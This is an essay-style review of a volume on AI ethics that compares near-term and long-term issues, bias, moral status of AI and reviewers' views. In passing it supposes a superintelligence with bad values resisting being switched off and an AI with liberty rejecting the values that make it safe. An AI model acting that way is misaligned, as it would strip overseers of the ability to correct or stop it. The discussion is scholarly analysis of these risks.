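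Human beings don't need such a right at present, since no one can change the speed of human minds in this way. For an AI, the right would fit the Fundamental Conditions Approach well, if the approach extends to other kinds of being. An AI whose owner could speed it up or slow it down at will would have little control over the direction of its life.

Symons writes that Liao also considers circumstances in which an AI could have greater moral status than a human person. If a superintelligence had that status, respecting persons might sometimes require people to give way to it. This would resemble the loss of control that alignment researchers want to prevent.

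Russell, by contrast, writes that machines are not entitled to pursue their own objectives and that a robot, unlike a human employee, "has no interests of its own". Treating a robot this way is harmless if it has no interests. If it had a right to liberty, designing it only to satisfy human preferences would look like servitude. Schwitzgebel and Garza would design an AI with the moral standing of a human to have self-respect and to be free to explore values other than those its makers might impose. But an AI with that freedom might come to reject the values that make it safe.

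In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AI. The simplest solution would be not to create such AIs, but they think this may be unrealistic and may not remain an option.

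## How are near-term and long-term issues related, and does the division hold?

None of the book's three reviewers reports an argument in the chapter about how near-term and long-term issues are related, or which deserve more attention. Liao's two groups of present-day problems, human vulnerabilities and machine learning vulnerabilities, could also include long-term ones, although this is an inference. A program that could replace almost any worker would cause the same kind of problem as one that replaces some translators, but on a larger scale. Better engineering may make machine learning failures rarer, but each remaining failure could do more damage if people rely on the system for more.

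### Bias and the learning of values

Another link, also an inference, is between two of Liao's points. He warns that programs make bad predictions when their data are inaccurate or leave people out, and he doubts that AI should learn its values from human behaviour. If behaviour is the data, a system that learns values from it can inherit its faults, just as a classifier can inherit bias from its data.

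Suppose Ana and Ben would each give a month's income to be rid of back pain. Ana lives next to a clinic and goes twelve times a year, while Ben lives two hours away and goes three times. A system that measured how much people value their health by counting visits would rate Ana as caring four times as much as Ben. Ten more years of records would only strengthen that result. The hospital algorithm involved a similar mistake, because it predicted spending and hospitals treated the result as a measure of need. A better system could allow for distance, but only if its designers, or the system itself, recognised that distance mattered.

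A version of this problem already arises in small research systems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of AI describes a neural network that Guarini built in 2006. He trained it on ethical dilemmas with the correct answers included, so its judgments depended on whoever supplied those answers. Dehghani and colleagues tested their program MoralDM (2011) against psychological studies of how most people decide particular cases. The entry calls this use of majority opinion "seriously flawed", since what most people choose may be wrong.

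Language models have made the problem more pressing. Railton wants machines to learn morality from a community, and Symons thinks developers of language models are arguably doing this already. But someone has to choose the community, and Symons asks whether an AI should learn about sex from Pornhub, or about race from the white supremacist site Stormfront. Developers who steer their models towards politeness use the standards of their own communities, so a model may end up with the outlook of a small group.

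Bad values in a superintelligence may be harder to notice and fix than bias in a classifier, even if the two problems begin in the same way. The researchers who studied the hospital algorithm could check its scores against patients' later health, but nobody has a similar record of the correct values. A hospital can also stop using a bad algorithm, while a superintelligence with bad values might resist being switched off.

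### Where other surveys draw the line

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, revised in 2026, first divides issues by whether they concern AI systems as objects or as subjects, rather than by time. Objects are tools that people make and use, while subjects raise questions about how the machines themselves should act. The entry places privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias and employment under objects, and machine ethics and artificial moral agency under subjects. It then turns to superintelligence, where it does divide by time, distinguishing "short-term" ethics, which deals with current and clearly foreseeable AI, from "long-term" ethics, which deals with new problems that might develop later.

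The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives actual dates:

- **Early 21st century:** autonomous vehicles and weapons, bias in law, privacy and surveillance, and opaque decisions.
- **From the 2040s to the end of the century:** AI governance, the moral and legal status of machines, human–machine interaction, and mass automation.
- **From the 2100s:** the technological singularity (the point at which machines match or overtake human abilities), mass unemployment, and space colonisation.

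Several of these dates look wrong in late 2026. The same entry reports that Jobin and colleagues examined 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in 2019, so work on governance began well before the 2040s. People now have AI companions, which Symons counts among the pressing new subjects for philosophers. Mass unemployment has not happened, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes AI's effect on the labour market as clearly visible. It cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report for the view that AI is creating more employment overall for now, and adds that there are signs this will change.

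The date of the singularity is harder to judge because it has not happened, but planning on a date after 2100 now looks unwise. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". AI cannot yet do all of that work, but it does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom both encyclopedias discuss, predicted a singularity by 2045.

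Forecasts about AI have been both too low and too high. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most predictions about AI's impact in the past five years were too low. But in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Almost a decade later, it had not replaced them.

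Surveys also place the same issue in different periods. Liao's volume discusses mass unemployment in the part on the near future, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places it in the next century. The hosts of the 2016 conference gave moral status as an example of a long-term question, but the encyclopedia puts it in the middle period.

### Four dimensions in place of two periods

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that such confusion arises because "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate dimensions:

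- **Capabilities:** whether the issue concerns current AI or much more advanced systems.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** how well people understand the issue, and how speculative it is.
- **Extremity:** how large the effects might be.

Each is a matter of degree. The first two are different meanings of "near" and "long". The other two are better understood as reasons for choosing a problem, since some researchers want to work on what they can study now and others on whatever might do the most damage.

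Prunkl and Whittlestone show that even a single attempt to define the two groups can use two different dimensions. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is far more advanced. A harm that current AI causes slowly over fifty years fits neither definition well.

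Three of the issues Liao discusses show that where an issue falls on one dimension doesn't determine where it falls on the others. The placements in the table are estimates, and someone who expects faster progress would change some of them.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in medical algorithms | Current | Now, and perhaps for generations | High for present harm, low for lasting effects | Serious for some patients, large in total if many hospitals are affected |
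| Job loss | Current to much more advanced | Now and over the coming decades | Fairly high for some jobs, low for mass unemployment | Anything from a few occupations to most of society |
| Moral status of AI | Disputed | Whenever such an AI exists, perhaps with lasting effects | Low | Possibly enormous, since software can be copied |

Bias is close to the usual idea of a near-term issue, except that its effects may last. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices made worse by current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality. They ask the same about privacy, because AI that needs a lot of data is changing what people consider normal. In the Royal Free case, for instance, the court considered whether patients could reasonably expect privacy. Even without superintelligence, people who get used to hospitals sharing their records may come to expect less privacy, and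 a law that relies on their expectations would then protect them less.

Moral status is the hardest issue to classify as near-term or long-term because theories disagree about which machines have it. The robot ethicist Kate Darling thinks that even current social robots should have some protection, partly because people who abuse them may start treating other people badly. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel base a robot's moral standing on its relations with people, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On their view, the question already arises when an elderly person is attached to the robot companion Paro. If moral status requires the ability to feel, the question arises when a machine can feel, which might be long before or long after one becomes superintelligent.

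Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that the dimensions are not independent. Anyone looking for the largest possible effects often has to accept more speculation. The two familiar labels would be good enough if nearly every issue fell at the same end of all four scales. The three issues in the table suggest that many issues don't, although three examples can't show how common the exceptions are. The labels still work for extreme cases, such as a biased loan decision and a machine that takes over the world.

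The labels "near-term" and "long-term" can obscure what people disagree about when they argue over priorities. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was not a threat, citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and how feasible it is to work on the risk now. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, addressed feasibility more directly when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

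People who agree about the technology may still choose different work for moral reasons, so a better forecast would not resolve their disagreement. Someone who puts the worst-off first might study how algorithms treat poor people today, however likely a later catastrophe is. Someone who gives future generations as much weight as living people might work on preventing that catastrophe instead.

### Essays that cross the line

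Two chapters in the part of the book on superintelligence also bear on the present. Taylor and her co-authors have good reason to want alignment methods that suit both current and far more intelligent systems. Nobody can test a method on a superintelligence, because none exists, and a method that works on today's systems may fail on a much more capable one. For example, a method that makes a program flag cases its training data don't settle could help with chest X-rays now, and might later stop a more powerful system from acting on a wrong guess about what people want. Researchers would still have to show that the method keeps working as the system gets more capable.

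Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn begin from the prospect of superintelligence, but Symons argues that many of the policy questions they raise remain, "singularity or not". Governments already have to allocate resources, make decisions they only partly understand and cope with rapid social change. He compares superintelligence to the state of nature, the imaginary life without government that early modern philosophers used to think about politics. Imagining superintelligence can likewise help people think clearly about policy, even if it never arrives.

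One of his examples is wealth. Bostrom and his co-authors ask what rich countries would owe poorer neighbours if AI made them vastly richer, and Symons replies that ordinary growth changes their duties too. It does, but the size of the change matters. Suppose lifting a poor neighbour out of poverty costs a rich country 5% of its national income. If the cost stayed the same, 35 years of 2% annual growth would reduce that share to about 2.5%, while AI that made the country a hundred times richer would reduce it to 0.05%. People might reasonably call the duty too demanding at 2.5%, but it would be very hard to refuse at 0.05%.

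Bostrom and his co-authors also discuss questions that would disappear if superintelligence or digital minds never came, such as political representation for artificial beings and control over their replication. A human voter can't make a million copies of herself before an election, so present-day politics offers little guidance on what to do about a mind that can. Symons's argument therefore works for only some of the essay's questions.

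O'Neil and Gunn's essay, in the near-future part, can be extended in the other direction. They argue that the problems of current systems are moral from the moment someone designs the algorithm, and use case studies to show that designers neglect the interests of the people affected. For the hospital algorithm, their ethical matrix could have set the patients' interest in care beside the insurer's interest in predicting costs, and so raised the question of what the score should predict.

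Massaguer Gómez would add the AI itself to the matrix, because it might be conscious and people might be harming it. He thinks consciousness would change every debate in the book, including those about weapons and companion robots. The proposal is hard to carry out, because designers can ask patients what they want but have no reliable way to find out whether a program wants anything. Still, it lets designers record that uncertainty in a tool made for present-day problems.

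### What the reviewers would change

Symons calls Liao's introduction excellent and says that it covers far more topics than the rest of the book. He criticizes the part on the near future for having no essays on privacy, bias, opacity, trust, fairness or explainability. He thinks O'Neil and Gunn come close, but mainly offer a method for understanding how people design AI. In his view, the book's most serious weakness is that it doesn't discuss in detail how AI is already changing society. The complaint seems fair, because Liao's chapter introduces several of the missing topics but, as a survey, can't examine any of them as closely as James examines unemployment or Asaro examines weapons.

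Kaufman goes further and would leave the long term to science fiction. Writing in 2021, she argued that machine learning was so limited that no scientific evidence could show whether predictions about superintelligence would come true. She recommended focusing on short- and medium-term solutions.

Massaguer Gómez, who reviewed the book in the same year, drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks philosophers should analyse AI's risks in advance, however unlikely they seem, because the possible damage includes human extinction.

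Kaufman's argument has weakened because it relied on the limits of machine learning in 2021, and much more general systems have since appeared. Even in 2021, a lack of evidence either way was a reason to be uncertain, not to ignore the possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that philosophers who reject the case for extinction risk should admit that they might be wrong, so discussing the risk can be worthwhile even if its probability is very low.

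However, Massaguer Gómez's argument can justify too much. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If trillions of future people also count, the expected loss would outweigh almost any present harm. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide everything, and they disagree about whether it is acceptable. But analysis requires far less sacrifice than, say, banning a technology, so one can support his proposal to think ahead without accepting fanaticism.

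Near-term and long-term issues have also moved closer together since the book appeared. Symons says AI ethics has turned from speculation about superintelligence to social effects and practical problems such as fairness. Yet Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) observe in *Desired behaviors* that alignment, which the book treats mainly in its long-term part, has taken "center stage" in AI ethics. These descriptions are compatible because developers now use alignment methods to shape the behaviour of models that people use every day.

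### Does the long term distract from the present?

Some critics object that talk of superintelligence takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the researcher Kate Crawford, who wrote in 2016 that such worries were a distraction from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". But some people who work on extreme risks think these are far more important than any present concern. Prunkl and Whittlestone say this has led to hostility between two camps that often misunderstand each other.

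The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues compared five years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out offer a little evidence that the publicity around the book had not pushed present-day concerns aside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 73 of the 84 documents gave a prominent place to transparency, 68 to justice and fairness, and 47 to privacy. But guidelines are easy to write, and critics dismiss many of them as "ethics washing", which lets an organisation look responsible without changing what it does. The figures also don't show where money and researchers went, or what the documents would have contained if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

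Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend evaluating particular risks separately from the politics of risk. A company might talk about extinction to avoid questions about its use of personal data. That would be a good reason to distrust the company's motives, but it would not make extinction less likely. Sætra and Danaher warn that without a better discussion, people may fail to manage either short-term or long-term risks.

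Müller (2025), in *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics*, calls the choice between the two a false dilemma, since any rational agent considers both short-term and long-term consequences. A funder should consider both, but with money for one more researcher, it still has to decide what that person will study. Research on detecting mistakes in a system's values might help with both near-term and long-term issues. An audit of a hospital's waiting list or a study of how to contain a superintelligence would probably help with only one, so the funder would have to compare the two projects on their merits.
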